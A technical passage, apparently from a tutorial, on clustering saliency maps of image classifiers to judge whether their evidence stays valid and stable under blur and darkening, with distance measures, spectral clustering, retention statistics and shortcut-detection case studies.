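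The next step is to shrink the maps. Going from 224 × 224 to 20 × 20 reduces a map from 50,176 values to 400. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank their maps to 20 × 20 by adding up the relevance in each cell, and got qualitatively the same results at 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50. Shrinking also makes small misalignments matter less. In signed maps, however, adding up values can lose information, because +3 next to −3 adds up to 0, the same as two pixels that don't matter.

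The maps then need a common scale. HUDD rescales every map of a layer using the lowest and highest values across all of that layer's maps. This preserves differences in strength between images, so a map that blur has weakened by half stays different from its original. Another option is to rescale each map on its own, for example so that its values add up to 1, which leaves only the pattern. The pattern matters most for testing whether the model keeps using the same evidence, and the tester can record each map's total strength separately.

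Rescaling each map on its own can fail when a map is nearly blank, because dividing by a tiny total amplifies whatever noise is left. A completely blank Grad-CAM map has a total of zero, so it can't be rescaled this way. Both kinds of map belong in a separate group, "no evidence found", before any clustering.

*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) cites a review which found that treating two saliency maps as probability distributions, with no negative values and a total of 1, was critical to comparing them. LRP maps have negative values, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) handles by taking absolute values. In a perturbation test, this can hide a real change. If a fence counts against "horse" in daylight but for it at dusk, its absolute values may be identical in both maps. Keeping the positive and negative parts as two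 separate maps avoids this.

An optional last step reduces the number of dimensions further. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the maps vary most and describes each map by its position along the first few. Attaoui and colleagues kept ten directions, a number they chose by trying several on one network's data. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each point to its near neighbours, then arranges all the points in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay together. The same researchers used UMAP to go down to two dimensions, where cluster quality on that network was about the same as in the full space. UMAP does not preserve density, so a crowded patch in its output may not be crowded in the original data.

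The directions PCA finds depend on which maps the tester fits it to. If the set includes 15 altered copies of each photograph, the altered maps largely determine those directions. Fitting PCA to the clean maps alone may discard a pattern that appears only in the maps of darkened photographs.

### Measuring the distance between two maps

Most clustering algorithms need a number for how different two maps are. Five measures are common, and a small example shows how they behave.

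Suppose each map is a 4 × 4 grid with the value 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. In one pair of maps, the two hot spots are in adjacent cells, and in another pair they are in opposite corners.

| Measure | Adjacent cells | Opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rank correlation | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Overlap of the top cell | 0 | 0 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM), whole grid | −0.07 | −0.07 |
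| Transport distance | 1 | 4.24 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching cells. In both pairs, two cells differ by 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling the maps to unit length first makes the squared distance equal to $2-2\cos$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. It ignores any rescaling that keeps the order, which is useful when a perturbation weakens strong values more than weak ones. But it gives the many cells with almost no saliency as much weight as the few that matter, and noise can easily reorder the near-zero cells.

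Top-pixel overlap compares only the $k$ highest cells. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses this kind of score to compare a map with a known correct region, setting $k$ to the size of the region. When comparing two maps, the tester has to pick $k$. If the maps share six of their top ten cells, dividing by ten gives an overlap of 0.6, while dividing by the 14 cells in either set gives 0.43. Studies use both versions, so their numbers aren't interchangeable.

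SSIM, the similarity index used in COSE, is −0.07 for both pairs when computed once over the whole grid without its small stabilising constants. Programs often average it over small windows instead. The score can then reflect that two hot spots are close, but once they are further apart than a window, extra distance hardly changes it.

Transport distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the only measure of the five that separates the two pairs clearly. It treats one map as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it into the other. With $P_i$ and $Q_j$ for the values of the two maps, $d_{ij}$ for the distance between cells $i$ and $j$, and $T_{ij}$ for the amount moved from $i$ to $j$,

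$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,d_{ij},\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=P_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=Q_j.$$

Moving one unit to the next cell counts as 1, and moving it from corner to corner counts as $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.24$. This suits a perturbation test, where a slight shift on the horse's head is harmless but a jump to the fence is not.

It gives a large distance to a map that spreads its saliency widely, because so much of the saliency has to move. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes this effect for models that predict where people look. In the 4 × 4 example, a corner hot spot is 2.41 away from a completely even map but only 2 away from a hot spot two cells along, so spreading the hot spot evenly over the map counts as a bigger change than moving it two cells.

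Published scores called EMD also run in opposite directions. *XAI-TRIS* divides the transport cost by the largest distance between two pixels and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* leaves out the subtraction, so a perfect match scores 0.

The main obstacle is computing time. A test with 16,000 maps has about 128 million pairs, and each pair needs its own optimisation. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022) clustered LRP maps to find training images of traffic signs in which an attacker had hidden a small sticker. It used a distance related to transport distance and kept only the pixels that made up the top 99% of each map's relevance, but the method still took far longer than clustering the network's activations.

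Their measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, compares the distances between salient pixels within each map, so the distance between two copies of a pattern is 0 even if one is shifted or rotated. This helps find stickers at random positions and makes alignment unnecessary. The measure would be a mistake for a robustness test, though, because a compact hot spot could move from the horse's head to a fence post without changing the distance. Both pairs in the 4 × 4 example have a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of 0.

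A practical compromise is to cluster coarse versions of all the maps using Euclidean or cosine distance, then repeat the clustering with transport distance on a few hundred maps. If the groups differ, the Euclidean or cosine clusters probably reflect small movements of the salient regions.

### Spectral clustering, step by step

SpRAy uses spectral clustering, which links the maps into a network and looks for parts with few links to the rest. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the standard procedure.

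1. Build a similarity graph. Each map is a node, and a link joins two maps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. The link's weight $w_{ij}$ is 1, or a similarity such as $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
2. Compute the Laplacian $L=D-W$. The matrix $W$ contains the weights, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each map's weights.
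3. Find the eigenvalues of $L$, from the smallest up, and their eigenvectors.
4. Look for the eigengap, the first large jump between consecutive eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of clusters.
5. Write the eigenvectors before the gap side by side as columns. Each row now gives one map's coordinates in a much smaller space, and a simple algorithm such as k-means groups the rows.

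The reason this works lies in an identity. Give every map $i$ a number $f_i$. Then

$$f^{\top}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

The sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers. If the graph splits into separate pieces, the sum is exactly 0 whenever all the maps within each piece share the same number, even if that number differs between pieces. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate pieces.

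Suppose there are six maps, three on the animal and three on the fence. Links of weight 1 join the maps within each group, and no links run between the groups. Each map has two links, so each group contributes the block

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. All six eigenvalues together are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The jump comes after the second, which indicates two clusters. One can choose the two eigenvectors for 0 so that every animal map gets the coordinates (1, 0) and every fence map (0, 1), and any algorithm can separate those.

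Real groups are rarely this cleanly separated. If a link of weight 0.1 joins one animal map to one fence map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14, and the gap is as clear as before. With a link of weight 1, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.44. The gap closes as more links connect the groups. In von Luxburg's example with four groups, it disappears when the groups overlap heavily, though even a person could not easily count the groups in those data.

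The eigengap can also come right after the first eigenvalue, which means there is only one cluster. A tester should be ready to accept that result. Algorithms that need the number of clusters in advance will always return that many, even if the maps form only one.

Many programs use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for some maps having more links than others. Von Luxburg recommends $D^{-1}L$. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the symmetric version, $D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, partly because it let them compare image sets of different sizes. In the six-map example, every map has the same total weight, so normalising halves the eigenvalues and changes nothing else.

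The choice of $k$ has more influence. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed von Luxburg's suggestion to set $k$ to roughly the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 5 for 200 maps and 10 for 16,000. Von Luxburg warns that results can be quite sensitive to the graph and its parameters, and that none of her rules of thumb has a firm theoretical basis.

Euclidean distance is about the same whether two hot spots are far apart or very far apart. This doesn't matter as long as every map has some close neighbours, because only near neighbours get links. But a map with a small hot spot that overlaps no other has no close neighbours, so its links are nearly arbitrary. This is another reason to work on a coarse grid.

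### What the other algorithms assume

K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each map to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its maps, and repeats. Each final centre is the average of the saliency maps in its cluster, so it serves as a prototype map that is easy to view. The algorithm assumes that the tester knows the number of clusters and that the maps in each cluster form a compact group around their average.

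K-means also works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size. When 5% of the images in one traffic-sign class carried the attacker's sticker, Schulth and colleagues used k-means to separate them with 99.5% accuracy. At 2%, the algorithm found none of them and split the untouched images roughly in half. A perturbation that shifts 20 of 1,000 maps onto the fence could go unnoticed in the same way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that SpRAy, which uses spectral clustering, also performs poorly under severe imbalance.

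Hierarchical clustering starts with every map in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree that the tester can cut at any height, so one run covers every number of clusters. The method assumes that the groups are nested, and it can't undo a bad early merge. The rule for deciding which clusters are closest adds further assumptions. Ward's rule merges the pair that least increases the variance within clusters, so it favours compact clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest two members, one from each cluster, and can form long chains.

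HUDD uses Ward's rule, partly because it avoids both repeated runs and the cost of averaging very large maps. Several of the same researchers later compared it with other algorithms on one network and dropped it because of a much lower silhouette index. This index compares a map's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

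A map with $a=2$ and $b=5$ scores 0.6. A negative score means the map is closer to another cluster than to its own. The comparison does not show which algorithm is best for saliency maps, because it covered only one network and the index gives higher scores to compact clusters.

DBSCAN groups maps that lie in dense regions. A map with enough neighbours within a distance $\varepsilon$ is a core point. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and all other maps count as noise. The algorithm determines the number of clusters and allows them to have any shape, but it uses one value of $\varepsilon$ for all of them. HDBSCAN extends DBSCAN by varying $\varepsilon$ and keeping the clusters that persist longest as it changes.

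The noise label is useful because heavy blur can produce maps that resemble no others, which k-means would still assign to a cluster. But the label can also hide a rare shortcut. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) points out that rare cases count as noise only if they lie in a region with fewer images than the chosen minimum. A tester should therefore check the maps labeled as noise as well as the clusters.

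Clustering algorithms that link similar maps in a chain have a particular problem with perturbed images. Suppose a photograph gets darker in ten small steps and its saliency drifts from a horse to a fence. Each map is close to the one before, so DBSCAN, single linkage or spectral clustering may put the whole series in one cluster, even though the first and last maps highlight different objects. One solution is to form the clusters from only the clean and most severely perturbed versions, then assign the intermediate ones to those clusters.

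Non-negative matrix factorisation drops the idea that each map belongs to one group. It stacks the maps as the rows of a matrix $X$ and approximates it by a product

$$X\approx AH,\qquad A\ge 0,\quad H\ge 0,$$

where each row of $H$ is a "part", such as a patch of saliency at the lower left, and $A$ records how much of each part a map contains. It assumes that maps are sums of a fixed number of parts that never cancel, so signed LRP maps need splitting first. A map that is 70% animal and 30% fence keeps both numbers, whereas the other algorithms have to choose. If darkness raises the fence's share from 0.1 to 0.4, the weights show the change even though "animal" is still the largest part. To get clusters, the tester can assign each map to its largest weight.

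### Which maps to put in one pool

With 1,000 photographs and 15 altered copies of each, there are 16,000 saliency maps to cluster. Clustering them all together can show whether a map changes cluster when its photograph gets darker. But the 16 versions of a photograph are not independent. They show the same object in the same place, so their maps may resemble one another far more than they resemble the maps of any other photograph.

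Spectral clustering can fail if maps from the same photograph link only to each other. With 16,000 maps, the rule of thumb gives each map about 10 neighbours, but each map has 15 siblings from the same photograph. If every map's 10 nearest neighbours are siblings, no link connects different photographs, and the graph breaks into at least 1,000 pieces. Von Luxburg notes that when there are more pieces than requested clusters, the algorithm returns pieces as clusters, so the clusters reflect only which photograph each map came from.

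This failure is easy to mistake for reliability, because all 16 versions of a photograph would also end up in the same cluster if the model kept using the same evidence. Counting the photographs in each cluster and checking what share of each map's nearest neighbours come from the same photograph distinguishes the two cases. A cluster may reflect a shared strategy if it contains all the versions of 300 different horses, but not if it contains the versions of only two.

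There are several ways to prevent it:

- Cluster only the clean maps, then assign each altered map to the nearest cluster. This gives fixed groups to measure movement against, but it cannot reveal a pattern that appears only under perturbation.
- Pool everything but forbid links between versions of the same photograph, so that each map has to find neighbours among other photographs.
- Draw one version of each photograph at random, cluster those, and repeat with new draws.

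The first option needs a cut-off. HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster containing its closest member, and its designers warn that every image then lands in some cluster, even if it belongs in none. A tester can label an altered map "none of these" if it is further from its nearest cluster than, say, 95% of the clean maps are from theirs. If many maps get this label, they are worth clustering separately.

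A second approach is to cluster the versions of each photograph separately. This shows at what severity the map of one horse changes, and differences between photographs can't affect the clusters. But each photograph has only 16 maps, and Critical Data warns that spectral clustering becomes unstable with very few samples. A table of distances between the versions, or a small hierarchical tree, is more sensible. Cluster labels also don't carry over between photographs, so the second cluster for one horse has no connection with the second cluster for another.

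The third approach clusters changes. For each altered photograph $g(x)$, the tester undoes any movement in its map and subtracts the clean map $E(x)$:

$$\Delta=g^{-1}\big(E(g(x))\big)-E(x).$$

Subtracting the saliency map before a perturbation from the one after it removes much of what is specific to each photograph. Suppose perturbing one photograph changes its saliency from 0.8 on the animal and 0.2 on the fence to 0.3 and 0.7, and perturbing another changes it from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9. Both differences are −0.5 and +0.5, so they fall in the same cluster, "from animal to fence", if the animals and fences are in similar places.

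Taking differences also cancels out any evidence that never changes, such as a source tag that the model relies on in every version. The tester therefore still needs the clean maps to know whether the evidence was valid. The 15 differences for one photograph share a single clean map, so any noise in that map adds the same error to all of them.

### Checking that the clusters are real

Most clustering algorithms return clusters from almost any data, so the tester has to check that the groups reflect something in the maps.

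The first check is to leave out a random fifth of the photographs, with all their versions, cluster the rest, and see whether the same groups come back. Each original cluster is scored against the most similar new one by dividing the number of maps in both clusters by the number in either, counting only maps that were in both runs. If the "fence" cluster had 55 such maps, its best match has 50, and they share 45, the score is 45/60, or 0.75. Leaving out individual maps would make the test too easy, because other versions of the same photographs would remain and keep the cluster together. Drawing photographs with replacement, as in the standard bootstrap, is also a problem because it puts exact duplicates into the nearest-neighbour graph.

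The number of clusters should vary too. A "fence" cluster that appears with four, five and six clusters is more convincing than one that appears only with five. Anders and colleagues built this into a score for ranking classes. For each clustering $C$ in a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings with different numbers of clusters, they compute a separability $R(C)$, which is high when the clusters are far apart compared with their own spread, and average the results:

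$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C).$$

A class with a high $\tau$ is worth inspecting. $\tau$ doesn't depend on a single choice of the number of clusters, though it doesn't identify the right number. In spectral clustering, the tester should also vary the number of neighbours, because von Luxburg knew of no useful theory about how the two settings interact.

Shuffled maps provide a baseline because randomly rearranging a map's cells keeps its values but destroys their positions. If clusters of shuffled maps have a silhouette index as high as clusters of the real ones, the real clusters don't depend on where the saliency lies. The tester can shuffle the set 99 times and count how often the shuffled index equals or exceeds the real one. If this happens three times, the estimated probability of getting an index this high by chance is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%.

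In the shuffled baseline, the maps for all versions of a photograph need the same rearrangement. Otherwise shuffling destroys the similarity between them, and the real maps cluster better simply because they contain near-copies. A shared rearrangement keeps the near-copies in the baseline, so the real maps can cluster better only through similarities between different photographs.

This baseline is still rather easy to beat, because saliency often gathers near the centre of a picture and shuffling removes that tendency. A stricter version shuffles each cell's values separately across photographs, so that the upper left cell of one horse's map gets the upper left value from another's. This keeps each cell's typical values and removes only the relationships between cells. Here too, the values from all versions of a photograph have to move together.

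Finally, the tester can cluster the photographs for comparison. Lapuschkin and colleagues and Schulth and colleagues both did this, and clustering the images did not separate the groups that clustering the saliency maps did. If clusters of dark and bright photographs match the clusters of maps almost exactly, the maps may be grouped by how the scene looks, and the clusters are weak evidence about what the model used.

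## Reading movement between clusters

After clustering, each version of a photograph has two labels: the class the model predicted and the cluster that contains its saliency map. Comparing these with the clean photograph's labels shows whether the evidence, the answer, or both changed.

### Four combinations of map and prediction

A map stays if it is in the same cluster as the clean photograph's map, and a prediction stays if the model outputs the same class as for the clean photograph. All the maps are computed for that original class. The map and the prediction can each stay or change, and each of the four combinations has several possible explanations.

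| | Prediction stays | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Map stays** | The model keeps using valid evidence, or keeps using a shortcut, or the map barely depends on the model | The evidence is in the same place but weaker, or another class has overtaken it, or the cluster is too broad to show a change |
| **Map moves** | The picture contains redundant evidence, or the model has switched to a shortcut, or the saliency method is noisy | The model has lost its evidence, or the perturbation affected the map and the prediction separately |

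COSE, a metric from Daroya and colleagues, counts a saliency method as behaving correctly in two of these combinations, when both stay or both change. To judge the model, a tester has to examine all four.

Too much stability in both the map and the prediction can be a warning sign. *STRIP* (2019) uses overly stable predictions to detect trojan attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the picture makes a tampered model output the attacker's chosen class. In one test, it blended a picture of a digit with 1,000 other digits. The predictions varied widely for a clean picture, but hardly at all for one with the trigger. These blends are so strong that a sound model *should* change its answer. A tester can apply this idea by including one perturbation severe enough to destroy all the valid evidence. If the map and the prediction still don't change, the model is probably relying on something other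 than that evidence.

A prediction can change while the map stays in its cluster because the score has only slipped below a threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and at sites in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. When their convolutional network did not report a finding, its maps were more concentrated if the finding was present than if it was absent. The researchers interpret these missed findings as near misses, with strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

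The change can also happen in a part of the model that the map doesn't reflect. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a trained model to new hospitals without labels. One method, T3A, changes only the templates the model uses to choose a class. The maps stayed identical, while AUC, a measure of how well the model separates the classes, fell by 0.134 on average. The researchers altered the model, not the images, and they note that such stability is partly expected when most of the network is frozen.

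When the saliency map and the prediction both change, the change in the map did not necessarily cause the change in the prediction, because the perturbation can affect both. NRTK's classification guide gives the example of a satellite picture of an industrial area. As white noise increased, the salient regions moved from the edges of the picture to the centre, and the model output "Residential". The guide attributes the new output to this shift, but the example is a single picture, and the noise could have caused both changes.

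A saliency map that changes cluster while the prediction stays the same is the hardest case to interpret. One harmless explanation is redundant evidence, where several regions of the picture are each enough for the answer. If blur removes one of these regions, the model can use another and give the same answer. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that alone gave a network at least 90% of its original confidence. Its most thorough search found two or more such sets, with no overlap, in about 18% of the photographs. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) used a different network and a search that wasn't tied to a grid, and found at least two sufficient regions in 48% of 3,923 photographs.

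Redundant evidence isn't always valid, though. In a photograph that a network classified as "tennis racket", Chockler and colleagues found three regions that were each enough on their own to produce that label. Two contained part of the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident with that region than with either of the others. A map that moves from the racket to the shorts therefore shows both redundancy and a possible shortcut.

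Where the map moves helps distinguish between the explanations. A move from a horse's head to its legs suggests redundant evidence, and a move to the fence suggests a shortcut. Noise in the saliency method can produce either move. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that which of three networks had the most stable maps after further training depended on which of two saliency methods was used.

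### Retention, transition tables and entropy

Three standard statistics summarise the movement over a set of photographs. Let $N$ be the number of photographs, $N_a$ the number whose clean map is in cluster $a$, and $N_{ab}(s)$ the number of those whose map at severity $s$ is in cluster $b$.

Cluster retention is the share of photographs whose map stays in the same cluster. For one cluster and for the whole set, it is

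$$R_a(s)=\frac{N_{aa}(s)}{N_a},\qquad R(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_a N_{aa}(s).$$

The cluster definitions have to stay fixed across severities. If the tester allows the label "none of these", that label counts as another cluster.

A transition table shows where the other maps went. Each entry is

$$T_{ab}(s)=\frac{N_{ab}(s)}{N_a},$$

so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal contains the retention of each cluster. The tester makes one table per severity, always starting from the clean maps.

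A second set of tables, comparing each severity with the next, shows whether maps return to a cluster they left. Suppose 60 clean maps highlight the animal, and 50 of them still do under mild blur and 40 under strong blur. Between mild and strong blur, ten more maps may have left the cluster, or 20 may have left while the ten that left earlier came back. The tables that compare each severity with the clean maps are the same in both cases. Frequent returns suggest that many maps lie near the border between two clusters, or that the saliency method is noisy.

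Entropy describes a single photograph. If $p_{ia}$ is the share of photograph $i$'s versions whose maps fall in cluster $a$, then

$$H_i=-\sum_a p_{ia}\log_2 p_{ia},$$

where clusters with a share of 0 add nothing. For a photograph with 16 versions, the entropy is 0 if all the maps are in one cluster, 0.81 if they split 12 to 4, and 1 if they split evenly between two. Sorting photographs by entropy is a quick way to find the ones whose maps move most. But entropy ignores order. A map that switches once, at the fourth severity, can have the same entropy as one that switches back and forth, so it helps to count the switches as well.

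No established versions of these statistics exist for clusters of saliency maps. The closest published measure comes from Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, who clustered a network's internal activations at several layers and described each image by its sequence of clusters. Their "path agreement" is the share of layers at which an image and its perturbed copy fall in the same cluster:

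$$\mathrm{PA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{L}\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d_i$ is the number at which the clusters differ for image $i$. With one layer, this is overall cluster retention.

For a network that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, path agreement and accuracy both stayed near 100% under mild noise. Stronger noise reduced agreement to 90% and accuracy to 93%. Shifting the pictures by up to 5% of their size, with no other change, reduced agreement to 80.6% and accuracy to 91.1%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that path agreement gives an earlier warning than accuracy.

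That conclusion needs some care because the two percentages measure different things. The paths covered four layers, so 90% agreement means an average of 0.4 changed layers per image. Between 10% and 40% of the images could therefore have changed in at least one layer. Some of the drop under shifts may also come from activations that moved with the picture. A tester using saliency maps would undo that movement before clustering.

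*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a related measure for models that first identify concepts and then use them to choose a class. Its "concept stability" is the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted image, divided by the number active in either. The proposed model scored about 0.3 higher than its baseline on average and was more accurate under 13 of 15 corruptions. The paper calls this a strong association between stability and robustness, but it compares only two models, so something else about the new design may have improved both.

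### An invented example with 100 horses

In an invented example, a network correctly classifies 100 clean photographs of horses, each with a source tag in one corner. Clustering puts 60 of the saliency maps in an "animal" cluster, 35 in a "tag" cluster and 5 in a "diffuse" cluster, where saliency is spread over the whole picture. The tester then blurs every photograph and assigns the new maps to the same three clusters.

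| Clean map | Animal after blur | Tag after blur | Diffuse after blur | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (60) | 40 | 0 | 20 | 67% |
| Tag (35) | 0 | 34 | 1 | 97% |
| Diffuse (5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| All (100) | 40 | 34 | 26 | 79% |

The diffuse maps don't highlight any particular evidence, so their perfect retention means little. The shortcut cluster is the more stable of the two clusters that do. This is plausible in a real model too, because a compact, high-contrast tag may survive blur better than the texture of a horse's coat.

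The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which works for small samples) are 54% to 77% for the animal cluster and 85% to 99% for the tag cluster. If there are several blurred versions of each photograph, the tester should calculate the intervals by resampling whole photographs.

Overall retention also needs a baseline, because some maps would stay in the same cluster by luck. If blur had reshuffled the maps at random but left 40, 34 and 26 in the three clusters, the expected retention would be

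$$0.60\times0.40+0.35\times0.34+0.05\times0.26\approx 0.37.$$

The observed 79% is far above that baseline, which rises when one cluster holds most of the maps. If 95 of the 100 maps were in one cluster both before and after blur, random reshuffling alone would give about 90%.

Now add the predictions. The network gets 16 of the blurred photographs wrong, all from the animal cluster:

| Animal maps | Correct after blur | Wrong after blur | Error rate |
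|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the animal (40) | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Became diffuse (20) | 8 | 12 | 60% |

The error rate is six times as high among the photographs whose maps moved as among the rest. If movement and errors were unrelated, at least 12 of the 16 errors would fall among the 20 moved maps only about once in 12,000 random arrangements.

In this test, movement off the animal is a useful warning sign. Checking the 20 photographs by hand would catch 12 of the 16 errors, and the other eight photographs would be false alarms. The result applies to this model under this blur, for photographs whose clean map was on the animal. It would need to be confirmed on new photographs before anyone relied on it.

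### Why the association does not show cause

Some horses may simply be harder to recognise after blur. Suppose 20 of the 60 horses are small in the picture and 40 are large. These counts add up to exactly the same totals as before:

| | Map stayed: errors | Map moved: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small horses (20) | 4 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| Large horses (40) | 0 of 35 | 0 of 5 |

The error rate is 80% among small horses and zero among large ones, whether or not the map moved. Horse size explains the whole association between movement and error, because blur destroys more of a small horse and so affects both its map and its prediction.

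Severity can act as a common cause in the same way when the tester pools several levels. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) compared the drift in a vision transformer's internal activations with its error rate, under 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. The correlation was 0.78 over all 75 conditions, but fell to 0.53 after the researchers removed the average effect of each severity. Some association remained, but much of the original correlation arose because heavier corruption increases both drift and errors.

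The map and the prediction also come from the same computation. Many convolutional networks average each of their last feature maps $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells and add up the averages with weights $w_k$. With a constant $b_c$ for the class, the score is

$$f_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}
=b_c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in the last brackets is the class activation map, which Grad-CAM reproduces up to a constant factor before it sets negative values to zero. The score is therefore the average of the map plus a constant. If blur lowers the "horse" score, the average of this map must fall too. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that in such networks the map isn't independent evidence about the decision it explains. The same loss of signal can produce both a diffuse map and a wrong answer.

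The tester should check whether movement predicts errors any better than the model's own confidence does. Chapagai and colleagues made this comparison using the position of a single map on each X-ray, with 303,768 decisions per model. Their score is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for one that always ranks correct decisions above wrong ones. For the findings that the convolutional network reported at its original hospital, the concentration of the map on the chest scored 0.484 and the model's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the maps to a warning rule based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011.

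In Hanoi, the concentration of the map predicted which reported findings were correct, with a score of 0.618. But the median score within each type of finding was only 0.53, much as the association in the horse example disappears within each size. The relation also changed direction between hospitals. At the original hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the rule learned there did worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

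These results don't rule out that movement between clusters carries information that a single map lacks. Stability has predicted correctness in a related task, answering questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) used the stability of weaker models' answers to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct. This identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers at 92% precision, while Gemini's own confidence identified 21% at the same precision. However, the paper measured the stability of answers, not of saliency maps.

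### Stable evidence can be invalid

In the horse example, eight maps became diffuse but the network still answered correctly, so a correct answer does not require a stable map. The network may have switched to the outline of the whole animal. A rule that failed a model whenever a map moved to another cluster would count this flexibility against it.

Stability is not sufficient either, as the real classifier that relied on source tags illustrates. If a second network relied on the tag in all 100 photographs and had the tag cluster's 97% retention, ranking models by retention would place it above the first network, which had 79%, even though the second network is worse.

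Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to rely on a shortcut. In the training pictures, cats usually had a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network's accuracy was 96.5% when the colours matched the animals and 54% when the colours were random. In the examples they show, the saliency for pictures with red or blue patches lay almost entirely inside the patch. Mild blur or darkening would probably have left both the maps and the accuracy intact.

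Somebody therefore has to decide whether the evidence in each cluster is valid, because retention doesn't measure validity. Validity depends on what the model is for. A source tag is good evidence for sorting photographs by agency but not for recognising horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifier used water to recognise boats, which might work well enough on a harbour camera but failed for a shipwreck on land.

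It is best to judge whether each cluster shows a valid kind of evidence before looking at the retention figures and error rates, since a low error rate can make a doubtful cluster look acceptable. Two people can describe the clusters independently and mark each one as valid, invalid or unclear. Their verdict applies only to the kind of evidence, so a valid cluster can still contain wrong answers. The network called a horse a cow in four of the 40 blurred photographs whose maps stayed on the animal.

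With those verdicts, the tester can report the predictions and the evidence together. In the invented example, the network classifies 84 of the 100 blurred photographs correctly, and 79 maps stay in their cluster. But only 36 photographs have both a correct answer and a map that stayed on the animal.

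## Clusters that expose shortcuts

Researchers have found real shortcuts like the one behind the "tag" cluster in the invented example. By clustering the saliency maps of whole datasets, they found classifiers that relied on source tags, watermarks, picture borders and the heads of shop mannequins. They compared maps of different photographs rather than altered versions of the same photograph, and altered pictures only afterwards, to test the shortcuts they suspected from the clusters. Their results show which shortcuts clustering can find, but not how maps move between clusters as a picture becomes blurred or dark.

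### Four strategies for recognising a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The one that relied on source tags was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of a picture as statistics and applies a linear rule to them. The other was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The benchmark's standard score is average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every horse picture above all the others. For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 and the neural network 81.6, so the scores did not reveal that the two models used different evidence.

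SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse":

- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- a source tag in wide photographs
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The neural network's maps for the same photographs formed a single cluster, and so did the photographs themselves. The four groups therefore reflect something about the Fisher vector classifier, or the version of LRP used with it, and not just the pictures. The tagged photographs all came from one online collection of horse pictures, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

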